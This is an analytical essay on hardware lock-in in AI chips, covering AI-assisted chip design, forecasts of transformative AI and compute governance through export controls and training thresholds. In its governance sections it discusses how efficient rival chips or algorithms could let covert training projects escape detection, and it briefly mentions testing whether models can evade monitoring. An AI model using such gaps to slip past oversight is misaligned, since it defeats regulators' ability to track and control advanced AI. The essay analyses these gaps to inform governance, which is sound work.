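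The nine months leave out much of the project. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from hiring the first team in mid-2024 to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* reports that in June 2026 the chip was in validation and early tests, and still had to go into servers and then data centres. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start using it for customers' requests later that year. On that schedule, the project takes about two and a half years from first hiring to first use. If AI had cut the nine months of design to nothing, it would still have taken about 21 months.

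It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its own software and hardware engineers, and Tom's Hardware notes that the companies did not make clear how extensively they used AI. The first TPU, a much simpler chip, went from project start to deployment in 15 months without language models.

AI agents can now design some chips almost alone. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor, and it produced a factory-ready layout in 12 hours. They estimate that the processor would perform about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The layout measures only 70 micrometres on each side, so about 175,000 copies would fit in the largest area that standard equipment can print at once. Two months later, the team's second version of the agent took 80 hours to design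 an accelerator for running AI models. The team acknowledges that the first version reasoned poorly about overall chip structure and timing, and needed very precise instructions.

The established suppliers of design software are selling agents too. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer them, that the companies define "autonomous" differently, and that the agents still depend on older tools. Synopsys expects to make its Autopilot platform, which has seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026).

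As with kernels, an agent can improve a circuit quickly when reliable software checks each attempt. For digital silicon, that software draws on decades of measurements. For a new optical or analog device, somebody must first make the device, measure how it varies and ages, and model its behavior. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis, reports that AI is cutting a design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year, but it identifies access to data and reusable designs as the main barrier, because most real designs stay inside chip companies. Those companies overwhelmingly make digital chips, so AI design tools may help the incumbent platform first and most.

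But agents could also ease one kind of lock-in, in which a technology stays unproven because too few people try it. Huxiu estimates that the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on chip design labour. If agents make design much cheaper, a small company could afford to try several unusual chips instead of one.

Materials research shows a similar gap between proposing a material and making it. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals with requested properties. The researchers had one of these crystals made, and its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. This is a real achievement, but it covers only one compound and one property. A material for chips also has to form thin, uniform layers on a wafer, survive hundreds of other manufacturing steps and keep its properties for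 years.

### Three feedback loops

Future AI could speed up far more of the process. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could help to produce better AI:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce more capable AI on the same chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does research of the kind that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now, so each chip does more.
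- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and equipment, so the world has more chips.

Software improvements can take effect within days or weeks because they need no new equipment. A better chip has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. If the software feedback loop becomes powerful first, AI may transform the economy while running on digital silicon, before the slower hardware loops have done much to improve rival technologies.

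The chip technology loop would help a rival most, but it involves physical work as well as thinking, and faster thinking shortens it most when it also reduces the physical work. Suppose developing a new kind of chip takes four years of analysis and design and six years of making samples, testing them and fitting out a factory. If AI makes the analysis and design ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 6.4. If better simulations also halve the number of samples and tests, and the factory work falls in proportion, the total is 3.4 years.

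The production loop could help whichever technology is ready. Robots that build factories quickly would at first be most useful for copying factories that already work. They could later scale up a rival technology much faster than any human-run company could, but only after the technology had passed qualification.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If experiments and factories sped up as much, the 22 years between the start of ASML's programme and the first product could shrink to one or two. This is the best argument that past development times are a poor guide to the future.

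Even so, AI that could do this might already be transformative by Karnofsky's longer definition, or very close to it. The acceleration would then come too late for rival hardware to help create that AI. A rival could still become important in the years before such AI had its full effect on the economy, especially if digital chip production expanded slowly.

### What could bring a rival forward?

A very large first order would help more than any plausible increase in growth rates. At fivefold growth, a rival that starts with 1% of shipments would reach 10% in 3.3 years, compared with ten years if it starts with 0.01%. The OpenAI and Cerebras deal shows that one customer can place an order of about that larger size. Its 750 megawatts would power roughly half a million H100s, including cooling and other overhead. That is about 1.6% of the H100-equivalents the industry should ship in 2026, although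 the deliveries will take several years. OpenAI could test the hardware before it committed, because Cerebras had been selling working systems since 2020.

A company such as Google could save years by developing a rival chip for its own use, as it did with the TPU, because it would not have to persuade outside customers and could adapt its models while the factory was still improving the chip. A design that fits an existing production line would save more years. A device that needs a new material, a new factory and a new algorithm would take longest, since AI cannot determine how such a machine performs at scale until somebody has built one.

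## What does hardware lock-in do to AI timelines?

Hardware lock-in probably brings transformative AI slightly closer if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, but could delay it if it is decades away. No rival paradigm could supply enough computing by 2028 to change the date, so the industry loses little by concentrating on digital chips until then. The later transformative AI arrives, the more a neglected alternative might have helped. Recent forecasts have moved sharply towards earlier dates, mostly because of evidence about algorithms and AI-assisted research rather than chips.

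### Will the current approach continue?

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building advanced AI in the present way, and argue that any alternative would start far behind in money and skills. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and companies must plan such investments long in advance. A new approach could not use what they have bought as efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a workforce in the present methods, with 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses on Coursera alone in 2023. These people are best placed to improve the methods they know.

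Success also weakens the incentive to fund anything else. Research on an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and switching could leave companies with assets they no longer need. Shah and colleagues don't know of a mature competitor that shows similar promise, though they accept that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past. They also see no obvious obstacle before 2030, citing a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues. It found that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be possible by then, despite constraints from power, chips, data and communication delays.

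The plan includes a counterargument based on rising costs. The cost of training a leading model grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion training run would rise to $80 billion in five years. Cutting that by a tenth would save $8 billion, about 17 times what Unconventional AI has raised. Shah and colleagues still expect the present approach to attract the vast majority of research investment. They are probably right about the next few years, because a new kind of computer takes longer than that to develop, however much it might save.

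But this argument is more about methods than hardware. Shah and colleagues define the "current paradigm" as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into ability, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. An optical chip that ran transformers would fit that definition, as would a spiking chip whose network learned from large amounts of data. They give systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains as examples that would not fit. The paradigm could therefore continue long after hardware lock-in had ended. The points about investment and skills apply reasonably well to hardware, but whether a mature competitor exists is a separate question for each kind of chip.

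### How forecasts use hardware

The price of computing used to be central to AI forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and then projected when a developer could afford them. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

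Models of this type combine three trends into one quantity, called effective computing:

$$\text{effective computing}=\text{spending}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

On the figures Shah and colleagues cite, spending on a leading training run has grown 2.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's estimate for operations per dollar is about 1.5-fold. The product is roughly tenfold a year. Changing only the hardware trend gives the following results:

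| Operations per dollar | Growth in effective computing | Time to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop improving | 6.8-fold a year | 3.6 years |
| Grow 1.5-fold a year, as now | 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| Grow 2.25-fold a year | 15-fold | 2.5 years |

Even if chips stopped improving today, a thousandfold gain in effective computing would take less than eight months longer. Dettmers's argument that GPUs have run out of improvements therefore matters less for near-term timelines than it may appear, as long as spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving. A rival that made all computing ten times cheaper overnight would bring progress forward by one year. Hardware matters more when other progress is slower, so if effective computing only doubled each year, the same rival would bring progress forward by more than three years.

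Newer models put more weight on AI's contribution to research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute it would take to build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based this estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers.

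A simplified version of the speed-up method leaves out computing. Kokotajlo estimates that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026 and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain above normal speed would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Hardware still contributes because new chips helped to produce the trend, but the forecaster doesn't have to predict chip prices.

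The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, did depend on an explicit hardware forecast. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's computing power would grow 40-fold by December 2027, with about tenfold growth in the world's stock and most of the rest coming from the company's larger share of it. The forecast implies a world stock of about 100 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold about 135 million by then, so digital chips alone look likely to be enough for this part of the scenario.

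### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts substantially in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

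The change came mainly from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which had a less than 4% chance in their August models. Their simpler methods, which extrapolate trends in research skill, reported productivity and the automation of Anthropic's work, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and none of them depends on a new kind of chip.

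Years before this evidence appeared, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of its safety plan, was giving roughly even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2028. He means AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, a lower bar than beating top experts.

Some forecasts are much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares these groups with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters whose median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050. LEAP's definition required AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

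The early forecasts deserve more weight than LEAP's median. LEAP surveyed its members in April and May, before much of the recent evidence was available. Most forecasters had also expected too little from the previous 18 months, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But all these dates are for when AI gains certain abilities, and the full effect on the world could take years longer.

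### Algorithms or hardware?

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 show more clearly where progress comes from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed tracking AI by how well base models, before any later training, predict unseen text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

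According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

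Bogaart and colleagues report that new chip capacity has grown at a fairly steady pace since 2024, so a sudden increase in supply does not explain this break. AI-assisted research may explain part of it, but gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its base models for two years, then fixed the problem. It applied two years of human research at once and used computing power that it had not been able to exploit. If so, part of the jump was a delayed effect of hardware.

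The shape of the curve fits this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The acceleration is probably real, but the loss data alone cannot show how much of it came from better algorithms.

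Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Before developers introduced reasoning models, the best scores were rising by six points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the 22-point gap would have taken almost four years to close, but OpenAI released the models 11 months apart.

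The strongest evidence for the role of algorithms comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but the size of the company's training runs is stronger evidence. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer operations, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations in early 2023. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from there, they would have passed 10²⁷ operations three years later, so the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ needed less than a tenth of what that trend implied.

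Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost about $420 million on H100s that cost $3 an hour and run at 20% of their peak speed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments, failed runs and serving customers. A cheaper chip would help more by allowing more experiments than by enlarging the final training run.

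Algorithmic gains also depend on hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which dividing a model into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If computing stopped growing, many such improvements would raise efficiency less. The table of effective computing therefore understates how much a halt in hardware growth would slow AI progress.

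Researchers disagree about how strong this dependence will be once AI does the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes limited computing power as the best objection to the idea that AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If the objection is right, automated researchers will soon have more ideas than they can test, and any chip that makes experiments cheaper will become more valuable. Otherwise, AI could become transformative on existing chips.

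Much of the past progress in algorithms could carry over to rival hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with published data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Improved data would work on any hardware that can train the same kind of network, whereas changes to the model may suit GPUs in particular. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

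### Three effects of lock-in

Lock-in most immediately speeds up progress by concentrating effort. When nearly all developers use similar chips, a better training method or a faster way to serve a model spreads easily. Suppliers can also invest in factories and memory without guessing which kind of computer will prevail.

Lock-in may also slow progress by keeping money and attention away from alternatives. The loss depends on how good they would have become, which nobody knows. Assuming a rival ten times as good per dollar gives an idea of the scale, though this is generous because complete systems have so far delivered little of the promised savings.

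Finally, lock-in makes a sudden hardware jump less likely, because fewer teams are looking for a breakthrough and any team that finds one must still build up production. A jump would require both a much cheaper kind of computing and algorithms ready to use it. If one did happen, though, it could be larger, because companies would have years of unused software and very large budgets to apply to it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a similar process with algorithms. Under a limit on training, discoveries that companies could not yet use would pile up, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

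Shah and colleagues' plan assumes that AI capabilities will not jump as long as computing and research effort grow gradually. A jump in hardware would mean that computing was no longer growing gradually, so the plan could not rely on that assumption.

| Effect | Arrival by 2028 | Mid-2030s | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated effort | Speeds progress | Speeds progress if digital chips keep improving | May have faded |
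| Neglected alternatives | Almost no delay | A delay of perhaps months | A delay of possibly years |
| Chance of a sudden hardware jump | Negligible | Low | Hard to rule out |

If transformative AI arrives by 2028, only the first effect is large. If 1% of spending on AI chips in 2027 went to a rival ten times as good per dollar, the world would get 9% more new computing power, worth about two weeks of progress at the present pace. To change the date, an alternative would have needed heavy investment at least ten years ago, and it is hard to name one that more money would have made ready by now. A jump in ability is still possible, but it would come from algorithms or better use of digital chips, as OpenAI's jump may have.

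A rival to today's AI chips that reached the market around 2030 could have a noticeable share by the mid-2030s, but only if it grew extraordinarily fast. If a tenth of spending went to chips ten times as good per dollar, new computing capacity would be 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been. That gain equals about three months of growth in effective computing at today's pace, or 11 months if effective computing were only doubling each year. Very capable AI could arrive well before it has its full effect on the economy. In the meantime, it could help develop alternative hardware, which would weaken lock-in.

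If transformative AI arrived after 2040, that would be evidence that something had held back the present approach. If the obstacle were the cost of computing, the neglect of cheaper hardware in the 2020s could have delayed it by years. If a crucial idea were missing, the hardware lottery might be the cause, because researchers would have spent decades on ideas that suited GPUs. If governments had deliberately slowed AI down, cheaper chips would have made little difference. A rival to digital silicon would also have had time to go from the laboratory to mass production, so lock-in could be over by then.

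### What if money or power runs out?

A milder slowdown may come first. Developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach their maximum useful length, about nine months, around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Developers can replace this growth by using more chips at once, if they can pay for and power them.

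A fall in funding would be more serious. If spending stayed flat while chips and algorithms improved at their present rates, effective computing would grow about fourfold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take nearly five years instead of three. It would probably take even longer, because companies would also run fewer experiments. The delay would give rival chips more time, and they could gain market share faster if total sales stopped growing. But the start-ups developing these chips also depend on investors, and they would have to compete with GPUs sold cheaply by bankrupt data centres. A long fall in funding would therefore help developers that already had a working product, but it could ruin those with only a prototype.

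A power shortage would favour efficient hardware more directly. Between the H100 and the B300, 8-bit operations per joule rose by about 13% a year. If AI's electricity supply stopped growing and operators replaced old chips as fast as better ones appeared, computing power would grow by only about 13% a year. Even with algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, a thousandfold combined gain would take about six years. A rival that did ten times as much work per watt across the whole system would then be worth two years of progress, compared with one year for a tenfold price cut today.

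Customers would want the extra computing. Bogaart and colleagues cite estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. But in 2027 or 2028, newer digital chips would be the only efficient machines available in large numbers. A power shortage would change the outlook for rival hardware only if it lasted into the 2030s.

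## What does hardware lock-in mean for governing AI through its chips?

Hardware lock-in makes AI easier to govern through its chips, because nearly all advanced AI needs one kind of hardware and few companies can make it. Compute governance means using control or knowledge of computing hardware to govern AI. Its main tools so far are export controls on chips and laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. A successful rival kind of hardware would weaken both tools, but more efficient training is already weakening the laws based on computing thresholds without any new hardware.

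### Why chips suit regulators

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing hardware with the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs. They argue that hardware is easier to govern because of four properties:

- Large numbers of chips are detectable. A leading training run needs thousands of them, usually in one place, with a lot of power and cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
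- Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A published algorithm is much harder to withhold. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
- Computing power is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.
- The supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung had the rest. Only ASML makes the EUV machines that print the finest patterns.

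Together, these properties could help a government see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the computing power, and enforce its rules. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips and physical limits on the links between chips, which would make very large training runs difficult. They want rules on training as well as on use, because a single copy of a trained model can run on few chips and thieves could copy its weights.

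Detection is the weakest of the four. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph does not show whether the computers inside are training a model or processing payments. Excluding someone is also harder when they can rent chips abroad. A commenter on the 2022 US export controls pointed out that Chinese customers could do this, and officials said they shared the concern.

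### What would other hardware change?

Excludability would persist if the hardware changed, because an optical processor is a physical object, just like a GPU. The other three properties depend more on the current platform.

| Hardware | Are large projects still easy to detect? | Can regulators still count the computing? | Are there still few makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom AI chips | Yes | Yes | More designers, but the same factories and memory suppliers |
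| Quantum computers | Probably, since most need unusual equipment | Only in other units, such as reliable qubits | Yes, but different ones |
| Optical chips | Less so, if they save much power | Roughly, with disputes over precision | Perhaps not, since older factories can make many optical parts |
| Analog chips | Less so, if they save much power | Roughly, with disputes over precision | Perhaps, if they need special memory cells |
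| Spiking chips | Less so, if they save much power | Poorly, since the work done depends on how many neurons fire | Yes, for advanced digital versions |
| Probabilistic chips | Less so, if they save much power | Poorly, since they draw samples | Perhaps not, since Extropic expects to use older factories |

Custom AI chips have already changed the last property a little. Regulators who tracked only Nvidia's customers would miss well over a third of the world's AI computing capacity. They could still track production at TSMC, which makes both GPUs and TPUs, so the factory is now a better place to check than the designer.

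Energy efficiency matters most for detecting covert training. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 65,000 H100s running at 20% of their peak speed. With cooling and other overhead, they would draw about 90 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A rival chip that did ten times as much work per joule would need 9 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use. If digital chips keep improving by about 13% a year, as they have recently, they will take nearly 19 years to become ten times as efficient. A rival that delivered its promised savings could make covert training much easier in one step. No rival has yet delivered those savings in a complete system running a large model.

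### How the United States measures a chip

US export controls on AI chips rely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

$$\text{TPP}=2\times\text{MacTOPS}\times\text{bit length}.$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is

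$$2\times494.5\times16=15{,}824.$$

At 8 bits, the H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. A B300 performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 56,000.

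Under the January 2025 text, a data-centre chip is in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the density threshold covers small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A second class covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 if they are denser.

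A chip above these thresholds needs a licence, and the chance of getting one for China depends on further limits. In January 2026 the US government began to consider some applications case by case, according to the Federal Register (2026). To qualify, the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet other conditions. Officials still apply a presumption of denial in most other cases, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

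| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the figures for the H200 and MI325X. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that a chip 1% faster would exceed it. Exporters must also add up the TPP of every chip in a product, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,600.

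An earlier measure shows how such formulas can become outdated. In 2006 the US government adopted one called Adjusted Peak Performance, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, describes it as the rate at which digital computers add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited scientific simulation, but Nvidia has removed much of the 64-bit circuitry from its newer chips. By this measure the B300 would rank below the H100, although the B300 is far better for AI. A change of number format within digital silicon was enough to make this formula misleading, and a move to chips that work on a different physical principle could do the same to TPP.

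### Do the rules cover optical and analog chips?

The wording of the main control leaves it unclear whether analog and optical chips are covered. The control applies to "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds. A grid of resistors or a mesh of interferometers is not a digital processing unit in the ordinary sense, but most practical designs also contain digital circuits for the rest of the work.

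The rule has two possible readings for such a hybrid. The formula adds up the performance of "all processing units on the integrated circuit", so the optical or analog part might count if the chip has any digital unit. Alternatively, only the digital units might count, in which case a powerful hybrid could score close to zero. A note in the rule lists "in-memory processors" among the chips it covers, which supports the first reading for resistor grids, but not conclusively, since some digital chips also compute in memory. The note does not mention optical chips.

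The choice makes no difference for today's largest optical processors. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, so its TPP is about 1,050 on the broader reading, which is below every threshold. The choice could matter for Microsoft's proposed optical machine. At the projected 500 trillion operations per joule and 800 watts, it would perform 400,000 trillion operations per second. With 9-bit weights, its TPP would be 3.6 million, or about 230 times an H100's, but it might be zero if only digital units counted.

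The secondary limits are also poorly suited to rival hardware. The density test counts only the area of dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which advanced chips use. A chip made entirely in an older factory has no such area, so its density cannot be calculated. The memory limit for China counts only the bandwidth of ordinary working memory (DRAM). A resistor grid that holds a whole model needs little DRAM bandwidth, so it would pass however fast it was.

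Another part of the export rules names "optical computers" and "neural computers." The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines an optical computer as one that represents data with light and whose logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices." A processor that converts its light back into electrical signals after each multiplication may not qualify. A neural computer has hardware that can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. That might include a spiking chip that learns, but perhaps not one that only runs a trained network.

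The same entry also covers "systolic array computers", which it defines as machines whose users can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. TPU users cannot do this, so the definition does not fit TPUs, even though the name seems to describe them. A rule that names a technology in advance may therefore not fit the machines engineers later build.

Export rules that apply to factories may be a better safeguard. Under the 2025 rule, when a manufacturer or packaging company exports a logic chip made with an advanced process, officials presume that it is a controlled AI chip. One way to rebut this is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion, so the presumption would apply if its electronic parts were made with a sufficiently advanced process. The designer could still rebut the presumption with a data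 sheet, but someone would at least have to ask what the chip does.

Quantum computers need a different approach because they do not multiply and add in a comparable way. A September 2024 BIS rule put quantum items under separate controls, with licence requirements for every destination. This is a sensible precedent for hardware that TPP cannot measure.

### Training thresholds are slipping already

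Laws on advanced AI often use the number of operations in training to decide which models to cover. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the largest models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold is appealing because developers can estimate the number before training starts, and small developers know they are exempt. But Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below 10²⁶.

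Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

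Lowering the threshold solves the problem only briefly. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 2.2 years. The lower threshold also covers many more developers, since 10²⁵ operations cost only about $42 million on rented H100s. A project of that size is also much easier to hide. Over three months it needs about 6,500 H100s and 9 megawatts, the same power that rival chips ten times as efficient would need for 10²⁶ operations.

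The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication could help a covert project. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the low count does not come from leaving out the later stages of training.

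Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" models need not include the strongest. If training Claude Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, as Nesov supposes, repeating it would still take 10²⁶. These numbers are guesses, but the objection is sound because what matters is how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Another commenter concludes that a pause could still work but could not last as long. That seems right, because each further gain in efficiency would mean that inspectors had to find smaller clusters.

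Algorithms are thus a more urgent problem for training thresholds than rival hardware, which is unlikely to reach useful scale before the 2030s. If such hardware does arrive, a threshold counted in operations would still work for an optical chip that multiplies matrices, but it would have no obvious meaning for a model that ran on coupled oscillators or random bits.

Measures of the model itself avoid this difficulty. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss can be compared across hardware if everyone uses the same test text. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own, according to Radar Digital.

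Anthropic would instead test a model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the developer's internal work. This approach is a better guide to danger than a count of operations, and it would apply to any hardware. However, it depends on access to the developer, so chips remain useful for finding developers who refuse to give it.

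### China as a buyer without the best chips

Export controls can also weaken the lock-in that makes them work. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 on an Nvidia chip, $2 on the best Chinese digital chip and $1.50 on an optical chip. An American company has no reason to buy the optical chip, but a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips would save 25% by choosing it over the digital one. In terms of Arthur's model, the controls remove the leading technology from one group's options, so a rival only needs to beat the second best.

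China has shown interest in this route. In June 2026 it launched the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab*). The laboratory, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power", but cautioned that researchers must solve fundamental scientific problems before the chips reach their theoretical performance.

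The laboratory also has a commercial partner, the Shanghai start-up Lightelligence. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lightelligence's shares rose by about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April. The company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. The share price is evidence that the company can raise money, but Zou's caution is a better guide to whether its hardware can train a large model.

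Besides saving energy, optical computing is attractive to China because many optical parts are large enough to print with older equipment, and China cannot buy EUV machines. But an optical chip also needs electronics, and with poor converters and slow memory it would lose much of its advantage.

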